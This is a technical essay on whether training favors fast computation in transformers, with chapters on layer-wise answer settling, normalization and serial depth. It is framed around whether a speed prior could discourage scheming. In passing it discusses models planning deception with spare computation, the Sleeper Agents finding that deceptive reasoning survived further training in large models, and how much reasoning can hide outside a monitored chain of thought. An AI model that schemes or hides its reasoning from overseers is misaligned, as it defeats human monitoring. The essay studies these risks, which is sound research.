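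The algorithm's runtime depends partly on what counts as a step. Finding the largest of eight numbers takes three steps if each round of comparisons is one step. It takes more if a step is a single logic gate, because comparing just two numbers requires several gates. If a step is one attention layer and the numbers are at eight token positions, the algorithm can take one step, because the layer can give each number a weight that rises so steeply with its size that the weighted average is almost exactly the largest number.

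We also have to choose when the algorithm ends. In the example, we could delete layers 4 to 12 without changing the output. Now suppose that each of those layers moves the 9 to a new slot, and the final matrix reads only the last slot. Deleting any one of them now breaks the output, even though the network has already found the largest number after layer 3. The algorithm's runtime is 12 layers if we count every layer the output depends on, but still 3 if we stop counting once someone who knew where to look could read the largest number. We would need experiments to find out how far the later layers of real models only refine an answer that earlier layers have already computed.

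Belrose is right that the algorithm has no single running time. But once we define a step and say when to stop counting, the weights determine the count. Different weights can give different counts, so this kind of measure passes the variation test.

Pressure is harder to establish. The two settings give the same output on every input, so they have the same loss, and the loss alone doesn't favor either. Training could still favor one if there are more ways to build it. Suppose each layer has 1,000 possible settings, of which exactly one carries out the comparison the layer needs and 100 leave a finished answer unchanged. With the working layers first, the pairwise algorithm has nine idle layers and $100^9 = 10^{18}$ versions. The running maximum has five idle layers and $100^5 = 10^{10}$ versions. If training picked at random among all the settings that work, it would choose the pairwise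 algorithm 100 million times as often as the running maximum.

This toy calculation is a fixed-size version of a speed prior, and it shows that such a prior needs many settings that leave the answer unchanged. If only one setting in 1,000 did so, doing nothing would be as hard to specify as doing a comparison, so each algorithm would have one version and the preference for faster algorithms would vanish. Gradient descent also doesn't pick settings at random. Hubinger said in the thread that he would be happy to count over a network's actual parameters, but that nobody understands them well enough to do it effectively.

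### Easy inputs and hard ones

An ordinary program can stop early. Suppose one takes 2 steps on easy inputs and 10 on hard ones. If 90 percent of inputs are easy, it averages 2.8 steps.

A fixed circuit has no instruction that skips the rest of the work. It has to compute both results and then choose between them:

$$y = g \cdot y_{\text{hard}} + (1 - g) \cdot y_{\text{easy}}$$

Here g is 1 if the input is hard and 0 if it is easy. On an easy input, the circuit still computes the hard result and then multiplies it by zero. It has the easy result after 2 steps but carries it through 8 more. The circuit therefore needs 10 steps on every input, even if only one input in a million is hard.

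This matters for which speed prior we have in mind. Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*, distinguishes two kinds for programs that perform equally well. A max speed prior favors the program with the least computation available for any one input. An average-case speed prior favors the program that uses the least computation on average over some distribution of inputs. If c(θ, x) is the number of steps that the algorithm implemented by weights θ takes on input x, the two costs are

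$$C_{\max}(\theta) = \max_x c(\theta, x) \qquad C_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x[c(\theta, x)]$$

The first formula sets the computation available to a program equal to the most it ever uses. Three hypothetical programs show how the priors can give different results.

| Program | Easy input | Hard input | Average, 90% easy | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rule, with search on hard inputs | 2 | 10 | 2.8 | 10 |
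| The same, with needless reasoning on easy inputs | 7 | 10 | 7.3 | 10 |
| One large set of rules | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Colognese was concerned that the second program might use its extra five steps to plan deception. The max prior doesn't penalize these steps because they don't increase the program's maximum runtime, which it reaches on hard inputs. An average-case prior does penalize them, so Colognese thought it would work better against deception.

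Whether speed favors heuristics also depends on whether speed is measured by maximum or average time. The max prior favors the large set of rules, which has a maximum time of 6, over the program that sometimes searches, which has a maximum of 10. The average-case prior reverses this preference because the program that sometimes searches averages 2.8 and the rules average 6. A search that runs only when a quick rule fails can take little time on average.

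If c counts the network's arithmetic, it is the same for every program in the table on every input of a given length, so both priors cancel. If c counts steps of the implemented algorithm, it can vary between programs and inputs, but a fixed network must include the layers for the ten-step route whether or not an input needs them. A bias that comes from leaving layers free would therefore follow the maximum number of steps more closely than the average. An average-case bias would need a penalty that increases only when the network uses the longer route.

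Colognese also says that two networks with the same architecture might have different amounts of computation available. For example, a network with a small optimization module and many hard-coded features would have less. This claim only makes sense if it refers to the computation available to the implemented algorithm. Colognese suggests that better interpretability tools, which help explain what a network's internal computations do, might let developers measure this quantity and penalize it directly. Ordinary training includes no such penalty.

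### Ceilings and preferences

A fixed number of layers is a ceiling on running time, whereas a speed prior is a graded preference. If c(θ) is the number of layers that an algorithm needs and T is the number available, the two give these weights, before rescaling:

$$w_{\text{ceiling}}(\theta) = \begin{cases} \pi(\theta) & \text{if } c(\theta) \le T \\ 0 & \text{if } c(\theta) > T \end{cases} \qquad w_{\text{graded}}(\theta) = \frac{\pi(\theta)}{c(\theta)}$$

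In a 12-layer network, finding the maximum of eight numbers takes 3 layers with the pairwise algorithm and 7 with the running maximum. Both fit, so the ceiling leaves their relative odds unchanged, while the graded prior multiplies the odds of the pairwise algorithm over the running maximum by 7/3. With 16 numbers, the pairwise algorithm needs 4 layers, but the running maximum needs 15 and no longer fits, so only the pairwise algorithm can appear of the two.

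The second case alone doesn't show whether training favors fast algorithms or the running maximum didn't fit in the available layers. Adding three layers would distinguish the two, because the running maximum would then fit. An effect that came only from the layer limit would disappear, while a graded preference for faster algorithms would remain with 15 layers or 100.

The same test applies to heuristics and search. In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov gives a budget of at most 50 serial steps, which is a ceiling in this sense. If a search needs 60 steps and a set of rules needs 40, training can only produce the rules, but a somewhat deeper network could implement either. He also argues that search leaves less room for a good policy, which holds only if the network has another use for the capacity that search takes up.

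Repeated training can turn a limit on computation into something like a preference for using less of it. Colognese describes a theoretical procedure, computational annealing, that searches for a good program among those whose average computation is within a limit, and slowly raises the limit until it finds one. If the limit rises slowly enough, the first program found will probably use close to the minimum computation needed.

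A cruder version trains a small network, then a slightly larger one, and stops at the first that performs well. Colognese calls this "clearly doomed" because the retraining would take too much compute. It can also be too coarse to separate fast algorithms from slow ones. On the eight-number task, starting with 4 layers would find the pairwise algorithm and exclude the running maximum, but starting with 8 would allow both. In each case the preference for speed comes from the order in which the developer tries the limits, and any single training run still imposes only a ceiling.

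One commenter under Belrose and Pope's post expected speed to matter less as networks grow. A larger network can implement algorithms that take more computation, so speed rules out fewer algorithms and simplicity has more influence on which one training selects.

In the same discussion, Hubinger cited *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment in which he and his colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively and then trained them further. He reported that the further training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. He first said that this disproved the idea that training naturally removes such reasoning. After a commenter objected that the researchers had put the behavior there on purpose, he agreed that "disprove" was perhaps too strong.

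The result is some evidence against the idea that training removes needless computation from networks of every size. It fits better with a limit that loosens as models grow. But larger models differ from smaller ones in width, parameter count and ability as well as number of layers, so the experiment can't show that running time explains the result.

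## Whether answers settle in early layers

If later layers mostly refine an answer that earlier layers computed, we could call a computation fast when its answer settles after few layers. A speed prior would then be a tendency of training to produce networks whose answers settle early. In the toy network that found the largest of eight numbers, the pairwise algorithm was faster in this sense than the running maximum.

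Researchers have also looked for the point where answers settle in real language models. They often find that layers in the second half of the network add much less than those in the first. This may reflect a preference for early answers, but it could also come from the network's design or the training loss.

### Finding the layer where an answer settles

A transformer normally applies its final matrix only after the last layer. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies that matrix after an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, write it as

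$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U \, \text{Norm}(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $W_U$ is the network's final matrix, and Norm is the rescaling applied before it. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring token is the one the network would predict if it stopped after layer $l$.

An early layer may hold the answer in a form that the final matrix can't read. The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and other colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for this with a learned adjustment:

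$$\text{TunedLens}(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Researchers train a separate matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$ for each layer so that the lens's probabilities come as close as possible to the network's final ones.

Both lenses show when an answer becomes readable. To find out which layers the answer depends on, researchers have to intervene. In layer skipping, they pass the residual stream around one layer unchanged and measure how much the output and the later layers' contributions change. In residual erasure, they replace the vector at one token, after a chosen layer, with an average over many examples. If erasing a token's vector after layer 40 leaves the answer unchanged, the network had finished using that vector by then.

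These methods can give different results even for a network we understand completely. In one version of the toy network, layers 4 to 12 each moved the largest number to a new slot, and the final matrix read only the last slot. The logit lens would find the answer after layer 12, while a tuned lens could find it after layer 3. Skipping any of the 12 layers could break the output.

### The second half of Llama

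*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) applies most of these methods to Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Most of its results come from 10 random problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions.

The first experiment compared the size of each layer's output with the size of the residual stream it adds to. This ratio dropped sharply near the middle of the network and recovered only in the last few layers. The direction of the outputs changed at about the same place. Most layers before the middle partly cancelled what was already in the stream, and later layers mostly reinforced it.

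Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of a model has little effect on what later layers add, but changes the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer does. When they skipped layers only at earlier tokens, skipping one in the second half made almost no difference to later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. With the logit lens, the five most likely tokens also start to match the final five around the middle of the model. They concluded that the second half adjusts the probabilities for the current token and computes little that later tokens reuse.

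This is weaker than saying the answer settles halfway, because the current prediction still depends on the late layers, even though those layers depend little on one another.

If the network solved problems step by step within a forward pass, harder problems should need later layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues defined a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect:

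$$d = \sum_{l=1}^{L} l \, \frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

Here $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer l. In a four-layer network, the score is 2 if the effects are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and 3 if they are 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The depth score didn't rise with difficulty on MATH, a set of competition problems, or with the number of steps on MQuAKE, whose questions chain several facts together. The test used 20 examples for each difficulty level and each number of steps. Residual erasure gave a similar result on an arithmetic problem, where every number in the prompt mattered until about the middle of the network. If the network had worked through the problem in order, the numbers needed for later steps should have mattered into later layers.

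However, the depth score in these tests counts only effects on future tokens. A late layer that was essential for processing the current token would add almost nothing to the score. The score is therefore better at detecting intermediate results that later tokens reuse than at finding the layer where a single answer settles.

Some models behave differently. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seem to gather information without building on each other's results from earlier tokens, and the network starts combining information across tokens only around layer 40. Csordás and colleagues also trained 244-million-parameter models from scratch on arithmetic, using both standard transformers and MoEUT, a design that shares weights between layers. All of them used more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, and models that didn't have to predict the question used more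 of their layers on the answer. This evidence comes from inspecting four examples by hand, but it suggests that fixed depth use isn't inevitable in transformers.

Fine-tuning an existing model had less effect. After 10,000 steps of arithmetic training, Llama 3.2 3B appeared to use much more depth by the aggregate measure, but on individual problems the change was mostly limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer.

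### How much the answer depends on the measure

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned some of these methods into single numbers. Effective depth is the number of layers that do work the answer or later layers depend on, by some stated measure. They estimated it in three ways:

- the layer where outputs switch from cancelling the residual stream to reinforcing it;
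- the layer where the logit lens's distance from the final probabilities falls below half its maximum;
- the layer where the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3.

For the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, the three measures give layers 11, 23 and 24, so whether the network settles before the middle or near the end depends on the measure. Across all the models and tasks, the first measure gives 43 to 75 percent of the network's depth and the third gives 86 to 97 percent. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are simple and somewhat unstable.

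By each measure, the fraction stays fairly steady across models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It also doesn't rise in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning, which suggests those models do better because they write more tokens, not because they use more layers per token. Hu and colleagues found that the fraction doesn't consistently increase with difficulty across HellaSwag (everyday text completion), GSM8K and AIME24 (a high-school math contest). By the first measure, seven of the 12 models settle later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, but none of those seven settles even later on AIME24.

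Gupta and colleagues reached a different conclusion by using the tuned lens to look at individual tokens in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction is one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 percent of the time after the first layer, but about a third of the time after the final layer. The final layer overturns about 80 percent of these early predictions. Words such as "the" first become the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives take until about layer 20.

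This doesn't necessarily mean that the network computes "the" faster. If the early layers predict common words regardless of context, they will be right whenever the answer is one. When a factual answer has three tokens, the first, second and third emerge at about layers 27, 20 and 12 of Pythia-6.9B. This difference is harder to explain by early predictions of common words. Once the first token is in the context, the others are easier to predict.

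In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), Curth, Lawrence and colleagues argued that the earlier tests of difficulty were too loose, because Hu and colleagues had compared very different tasks and averaged over every token of long answers. Curth and colleagues instead used short stories about family relationships, where each answer is a single token. In a two-step story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, so Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. They generated 100 test stories for each length from two to ten steps.

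In most of the smaller pretrained models, the logit lens shows accuracy rising at the same layer for stories of every length. In several of the larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rises several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence that models use more depth on harder problems.

Fine-tuning all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task made the pattern clearer, with accuracy on longer stories rising at later layers. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. LoRA, which here trained only small additions to the attention weights, avoided both problems. With LoRA, the logit lens showed no difference between short and long stories, but experiments that swapped vectors between two versions of a story still showed the network using more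 layers on the long ones.

These experiments show that the layer where an answer settles passes the variation test, because it can differ between settings of the weights in one architecture, unlike the number of operations. They don't show whether training tends to produce settings where answers settle earlier.

### What the loss rewards

Standard next-token training computes the loss only from the final probabilities, so it doesn't directly reward reaching an answer in an early layer. Some developers add a loss at intermediate layers to reward this.

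It can reward early computation indirectly. Attention in layer 61 can read what the model had computed at earlier tokens by the end of layer 60, but nothing from later layers. If a result is useful to later tokens, computing it early leaves them more layers to build on it. This would help explain why the first half of Llama serves future tokens and the second half mostly serves the current one. But here early computation lowers the loss by improving later predictions, whereas the pressure test compares settings with equal loss.

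Late layers can also reduce the loss after the top answer has settled, by changing its probability. If the network gives the correct token a probability of 0.6, the loss on that token is ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51. Raising the probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to about 0.11 without changing the top answer. Lowering a probability can help too, if the network is overconfident. Curth and colleagues found that in almost all the models they tested, the last layers shift some probability away from the family words. They suggest this may improve calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right.

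Using every layer to refine the answer seems to improve a network's predictions. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted a formula to about 200 published training results and found that the part of the loss due to limited depth is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. If a 64-layer network left half its layers idle, we would expect that part of the loss to double.

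Liu and colleagues measured how far each layer of Pythia-410M turns the residual stream. For 99.6 percent of tokens, the middle layers all make small changes of similar size. For the other 0.4 percent, mostly the first tokens of documents, the residual stream stops changing early. Deeper Pythia models make smaller changes per layer. The researchers think most layers act like an ensemble, each making a similar estimate with different errors, so that adding layers averages the errors out.

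This weakens the idea that training favors fast algorithms because they leave more layers free. In a language model, training uses those layers for further computation that lowers the loss.

A comparison between small and large models supports the same conclusion. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of the 28-layer 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model seems to spread the same computation over all 48 layers. If training strongly favored using few layers, the larger model might have finished that computation by layer 28 or sooner. This evidence comes from a single pair of models, which also differ in width.

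### Why late layers do less

Nearly all the models in these studies use pre-layer normalization, or pre-norm. Each layer computes its output from a copy of the residual stream rescaled to a standard size, then adds that output to the unscaled stream. The stream therefore tends to grow, and each new output tends to change it less.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates that if every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$ after L layers. The second layer then turns the stream by about 45 degrees. After 64 layers, the stream has a length of about 8, so layer 65 turns it by only about 7 degrees. Layer 65 would have to produce an output eight times as large to turn the stream as much as the second layer does.

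Training could make the weights of late layers larger, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages this. Weight decay may therefore weaken late layers even without any preference for fewer steps. It doesn't prevent every way of producing large outputs, though. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that they probably come from the scaling factor in each block's normalization step.

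Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame pre-norm for the weakness of late layers, which they call the curse of depth. The derivative of a pre-norm layer is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = I + J$$

I is the identity matrix, which represents the unchanged stream, and J is the effect of the layer's own computation. J shrinks as the stream's variance grows, so a deep layer passes its input along almost unchanged.

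One experiment compared two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where normalization takes place. In the pre-norm model, removing almost any layer after the first had little effect. In the post-norm model, which normalizes the residual stream after each addition and so stops it from growing, early layers were easy to remove and late layers were important. A general preference for early answers should have appeared in both models. This is good evidence that architecture affects where answers settle, although the models were small.

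Post-norm networks seem to lose little performance by using their late layers. According to *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026), post-norm and pre-norm perform almost equally well when all layers train together. At extreme depths, however, *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that post-norm training fails at 192 layers or more, and pre-norm stops improving after 256. Layers that training can't use well may end up doing little, even if nothing favors short computations.

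Growth of the stream isn't a complete explanation either. Sun and colleagues proposed dividing the normalized input of layer l by $\sqrt{l}$, which slows the growth, and reported lower training loss and more useful late layers. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) reports that answers settled earlier in a 1.7-billion-parameter model with this change than in the unmodified one.

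An older explanation concerns how gradients travel. In 2016, Veit, Wilber and Belongie described residual networks, which add each layer's output to a running total as transformers do, as ensembles of relatively shallow networks. Belrose and Pope use the same picture to argue that scheming would be hard to fit into a deep network. The gradient through 80 layers is a product of 80 factors of the form I + J. Multiplying it out gives $2^{80}$ terms, one for each choice of which layers the gradient passes through or bypasses.

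As a rough sketch, suppose each J is the number 0.1. A path through k layers then contributes $0.1^k$, and there are $\binom{80}{k}$ paths of that length. The average path, weighted by contribution, passes through only about 7 of the 80 layers. Most of the training signal would come from short paths, so training might first find improvements that need few layers to work together. This would be a bias toward shallow computation, at least early in training.

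Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, provide evidence on what happens later. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the outputs of an earlier and a later layer, they measure how much the first changes the second:

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) - g_j(h)$$

This is zero if the later layer would have written the same thing anyway. For larger groups, they subtract everything smaller groups can explain, leaving only what the layers produce together.

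They tracked this quantity in seven models, for groups of two to six adjacent layers. It grew during pretraining in all 35 combinations. In Pythia-1.4B, its size relative to the last layer's output rose from 0.35 to 0.58 for pairs, and from 0.02 to 1.23 for groups of six. In every case, removing it hurt predictions more than removing a random vector of the same size. For groups of three in Pythia-6.9B, removing it multiplied perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 809, while removing the random vector multiplied it by 2. In Amber-7B the factors were only 1.8 and 1.05.

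Pretraining makes neighboring layers more dependent on one another, which is evidence against a strong pressure toward shallow computation. This isn't a direct test of a preference for fewer layers at equal loss, because the loss also falls during pretraining. A weak preference could exist but be outweighed by the benefit of better predictions.

### Models with equal loss

Kapl and colleagues came closest to the comparison that the pressure test requires. They trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model normally and grew two others from a few layers to the same final depth. The two growing methods, MIDAS and LIDAS, repeatedly insert copies of existing layers into the middle of the network. MIDAS copies a whole block, while LIDAS copies the layers around the exact midpoint. A fourth model used the scaling that Sun and colleagues proposed.

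| Training method | Held-out loss | Math word problems (%) | Reasoning primitives (%) | Where accuracy peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.96 | 13.75 | 34.84 | Near its final value by layer 18 |
| Sun and colleagues' scaling | 1.97 | 11.00 | 44.38 | Earlier than standard |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.07 | 40.88 | The last layer |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.59 | 47.34 | The last layer |

The primitives are small synthetic reasoning tasks, and the last column is for a tuned-lens test on one of them. The standard and LIDAS models have the same loss, but their answers settle at different depths, so the loss doesn't determine that depth. The order in which layers enter training affects it.

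The standard model settles on its answer earlier than grown models do, but this doesn't establish that a speed prior produced it. A general preference for early answers should affect grown models too, yet they use their last layers more. The result shows that ordinary training has some bias that growing removes or outweighs. That bias could come from residual growth or short gradient paths, neither of which requires a preference for speed. To show such a preference, researchers would need to train many models to the same loss and find that training keeps reaching the ones that settle early, even after controlling for these effects.

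Weak late layers also appear in protein models, where skipping them usually has only a minor effect on the rest of the computation (*From Words to Amino Acids*, 2026). Models that don't predict tokens in order have a second weak region among their early layers. A preference for settling early would leave idle layers at the end of the network, so it wouldn't explain this second region.

### Would a search settle later?

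For the discrimination test, a search should settle later than heuristics that perform equally well. None of these experiments compares a search with such heuristics. Curth and colleagues varied the number of family relations a model has to combine, but combining them doesn't require comparing candidates. Late answers also aren't necessarily a sign of better reasoning. In Kapl and colleagues' results, the model with the earliest answers scored well above the standard model on the primitives.

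Networks' processing of multiple-choice questions looks more like search. Gupta and colleagues found that the available options become the top predictions in the first half of the network, and their order keeps changing in the second half. To test this, they inserted a vector from a sentiment question into the run for a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted it in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in a later one. The network therefore narrows down the candidates before choosing one, as a search would. But the prompt supplies the candidates, and a learned rule could choose among them without evaluating each one.

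An answer can also settle later with heuristics than with a search. Suppose an 80-layer network chooses between 16 chess moves. One setting of the weights scores all 16 in the first eight layers, then finds the best in four rounds of pairwise comparison, one per layer, so the answer settles at layer 12. Another setting spreads many rules over all 80 layers, and each rule adds a little to the scores of some of the moves. If two moves stay nearly tied for the best score, the answer doesn't settle until the last rules have been applied.

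If both settings perform equally well, a preference for early answers would favor the search. The rules look slower by this measure, even though their votes are independent and each round of the search depends on the previous one.

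## Serial depth

Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Two networks that do the same number of operations can have different serial depths. Serial depth is the time the computation would take with unlimited parallel processors, so it is a natural meaning of "speed" for a network that does most of its arithmetic in parallel.

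The number of layers is only a rough guide to serial depth, because a layer can contain more or fewer steps depending on its design. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses a measure from complexity theory instead of a layer count to study how much reasoning a language model can do without writing it down. Many models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of bad behavior. This works best if long reasoning has to pass through the chain of thought.

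### From circuits to language models

The circuit depth of a function is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes it, where a circuit's depth is its longest path from an input to an output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuits whose wires carry numbers instead of bits. Each gate takes one step. It either combines two numbers, for example by adding them or taking the larger, or applies a function to a single number. For a network with S parameters and weights θ, the depth is

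$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \text{length}(P)$$

Here C ranges over the circuits that compute the network's function $f_\theta$, and P over the paths through C. The number of gates in C must grow no faster than a fixed power of S. Without that limit, a very large lookup table could compute any function in a fairly short chain.

Opaque serial depth extends this to a model that runs many times. It is the largest circuit depth between points in the computation that we count as interpretable to people. If every token counts as interpretable, the chain starts again at each token, and an ordinary transformer's opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass. Some experimental models instead feed their final vector straight back into the first layer, so a thousand rounds would multiply the depth by a thousand.

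Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound. Their algorithm adds up the steps along every path from one interpretable point to the next and keeps the largest total. It splits any operation on many numbers into gates with two inputs. Adding n numbers takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ steps, because each step adds the numbers in pairs and halves how many are left.

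Their small example is an MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The hidden units apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights simultaneously (1 step), adds the results (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), which takes 4.
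- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the results (2 steps), which takes 3.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would raise the number of multiplications from 24 to 80 but the depth only from 9 to 11.

### The bounds for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open language models from Google. T is the number of tokens in the context.

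| Model | Layers | Bound on depth | At the longest context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Only eight of the 12B model's 48 layers attend to the whole context. The other 40 attend to a window of recent tokens. Each of the eight adds up T numbers twice, where T is the context length, so there are 16 sums in total. Each sum takes log₂ T steps, rounded up, which is 17 at the model's maximum context of 128,000 tokens. Context length therefore contributes 16 × 17 = 272 steps, or about 3 percent of the total. Doubling the context adds only 16 steps, although it doubles the work that those eight layers do to attend from the last token.

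These figures are upper bounds on the serial depth the architecture allows, not measurements of what a trained model does. The calculation uses the number of layers, their widths and the context length, but not the weights, so an untrained copy of Gemma gets the same bound as the trained one. The bound therefore fails the variation test as a quantity for a speed prior to penalize.

The definition allows serial depth to depend on the weights. If every layer of Gemma 3 1B added zero to the residual stream, a circuit could leave out all 26 layers and compute the same function in 48 steps. But even the exact circuit depth couldn't distinguish a search from heuristics that give identical outputs, because it depends only on the function computed. To compare them, we need the length of the serial chain in the algorithm that the weights implement.

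The bounds also depend on how hard someone looks for a shorter circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that calculates them automatically, and it gives 11,268 for the 12B model, 29 percent more than the calculation by hand. The program misses some shortcuts, such as including a constant in a sum instead of adding it afterwards. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half of 4,490. Its calculation lets a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can replace several, and runs some of the normalization in parallel with other operations.

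A long chain of steps needn't contain much reasoning either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a normalization procedure twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run takes 100 steps, which adds 12,200 steps in total. The procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Redwood Research considers the model's high score a flaw in the measure.

### Are expert models shallower?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, probably have less serial depth than dense models. Their program's figure for serial depth was 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But the mixture-of-experts model also had fewer layers (28 against 48), a smaller width (2,048 against 3,840) and a shorter context (512 tokens against 128,000).

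We can estimate how much of the gap these differences explain by applying the rules for Gemma to a dense model of the same shape as the expert model. If its MLPs are four times as wide as its residual stream, its depth calculated by hand is about 4,700. The program's figures are about 28 percent higher than the hand calculations, so it would give about 6,000. These differences therefore explain nearly three-quarters of the gap without any routing.

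Most of the rest may come from normalization. Gemma normalizes its vectors at more points than a standard transformer, and without those extra steps the estimate for the dense model falls to about 4,400. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their expert model "vanilla", so it may well lack them.

Routing should hardly shorten the chain. The experts run side by side, and combining the outputs of eight experts takes three rounds of addition. A single MLP eight times as wide would also need three extra rounds, because it has eight times as many numbers to add. Experts do allow more parameters without more layers, and this model fits 91 billion parameters into 28 layers. If developers use experts in place of layers, their models will be shallower, but a dense model with equally few layers would be about as shallow.

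### Sixty-four outcomes

Suppose a network solves a puzzle with four options at every move by looking three moves ahead, which gives it 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 final positions to evaluate. This search is easier to count in layers than in gates. A layer of Gemma 3 1B contributes about 170 steps to the bound, but many of them are rounds of addition inside large sums, which a search can't use as separate decisions. Assume that working out the result of a move takes one layer, scoring a final position takes four, and comparing two scores takes one.

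The network can do all of this in parallel. Three layers produce 4, then 16, then 64 positions. The next four layers score all 64 positions at once, and six rounds of pairwise comparison, one per layer, find the best. The chain is 3 + 4 + 6 = 13 layers long.

It could also evaluate the 64 outcomes one after another. Each would need three layers for the moves, four for the score and one to compare that score with the best so far, for a total of 64 × 8 = 512 layers. Both versions choose the same move, but the largest Gemma 3 model has only 62 layers, so only the parallel version fits.

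With b options per move and m moves, the two chains have lengths

$$D_{\text{parallel}} = m + 4 + m \log_2 b \qquad D_{\text{serial}} = b^m (m + 5)$$

Looking ten moves ahead in parallel, with four options at each move, takes 34 layers, which still fits within the network's depth. But the network would have to hold and score 1,048,576 positions at once, so it would run out of room for them long before it ran out of layers.

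As in the earlier comparison of circuits, rules that choose equally good moves can need a longer chain of steps than the parallel search, because one rule may depend on the result of another. Some searches therefore need more serial depth than equally good heuristics and others need less, so serial depth fails the discrimination test as a general claim.

A depth limit excludes long searches in which each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Depth-first search, for example, follows one branch until it reaches a dead end, then goes back and tries another. Many chess programs use the scores found so far to decide which moves to examine further. Another method repeatedly improves a single candidate. A network can fit a few rounds of these methods into one pass. If a round takes eight layers, a 62-layer network can fit seven.

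Theoretical work on transformers shows the same division. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, study networks that look for a path between two points, or nodes, in a graph. Two layers are enough for depth-first search if the model writes down each node it visits, because every forward pass then has to choose only the next node. With k layers, where k is at least 3, the network can also look ahead within each pass, over a distance of

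$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

links. That is 3 links with four layers and 129 with ten. The distance grows so quickly because the network explores in parallel. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) proposes a similar mechanism for trained transformers. At every node, the network stores the set of nodes it can reach from there. Each layer merges this set with the set of a node at its edge, so the set can double in size.

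This method avoids the explosion of the game tree because different routes to the same node share one entry. But Ma and Sojoudi's construction needs vectors whose length grows in proportion to the number of nodes, which is practical for a small graph but not for the positions in chess.

### What complexity theory says about planning

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) gives a reason to doubt that planning can be done at low depth, though it does not rule it out. The paper is about problems in which an action may lead to any of several states by chance, and the task is to find the policy with the best expected result. Ordinary programs can solve these problems in polynomial time, but the paper proves that they are among the hardest polynomial-time problems to speed up by working in parallel. If a circuit of reasonable size could solve them in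 a depth that grows only like a power of log n, where n is the size of the problem, then such circuits could solve every polynomial-time problem, which most complexity theorists doubt.

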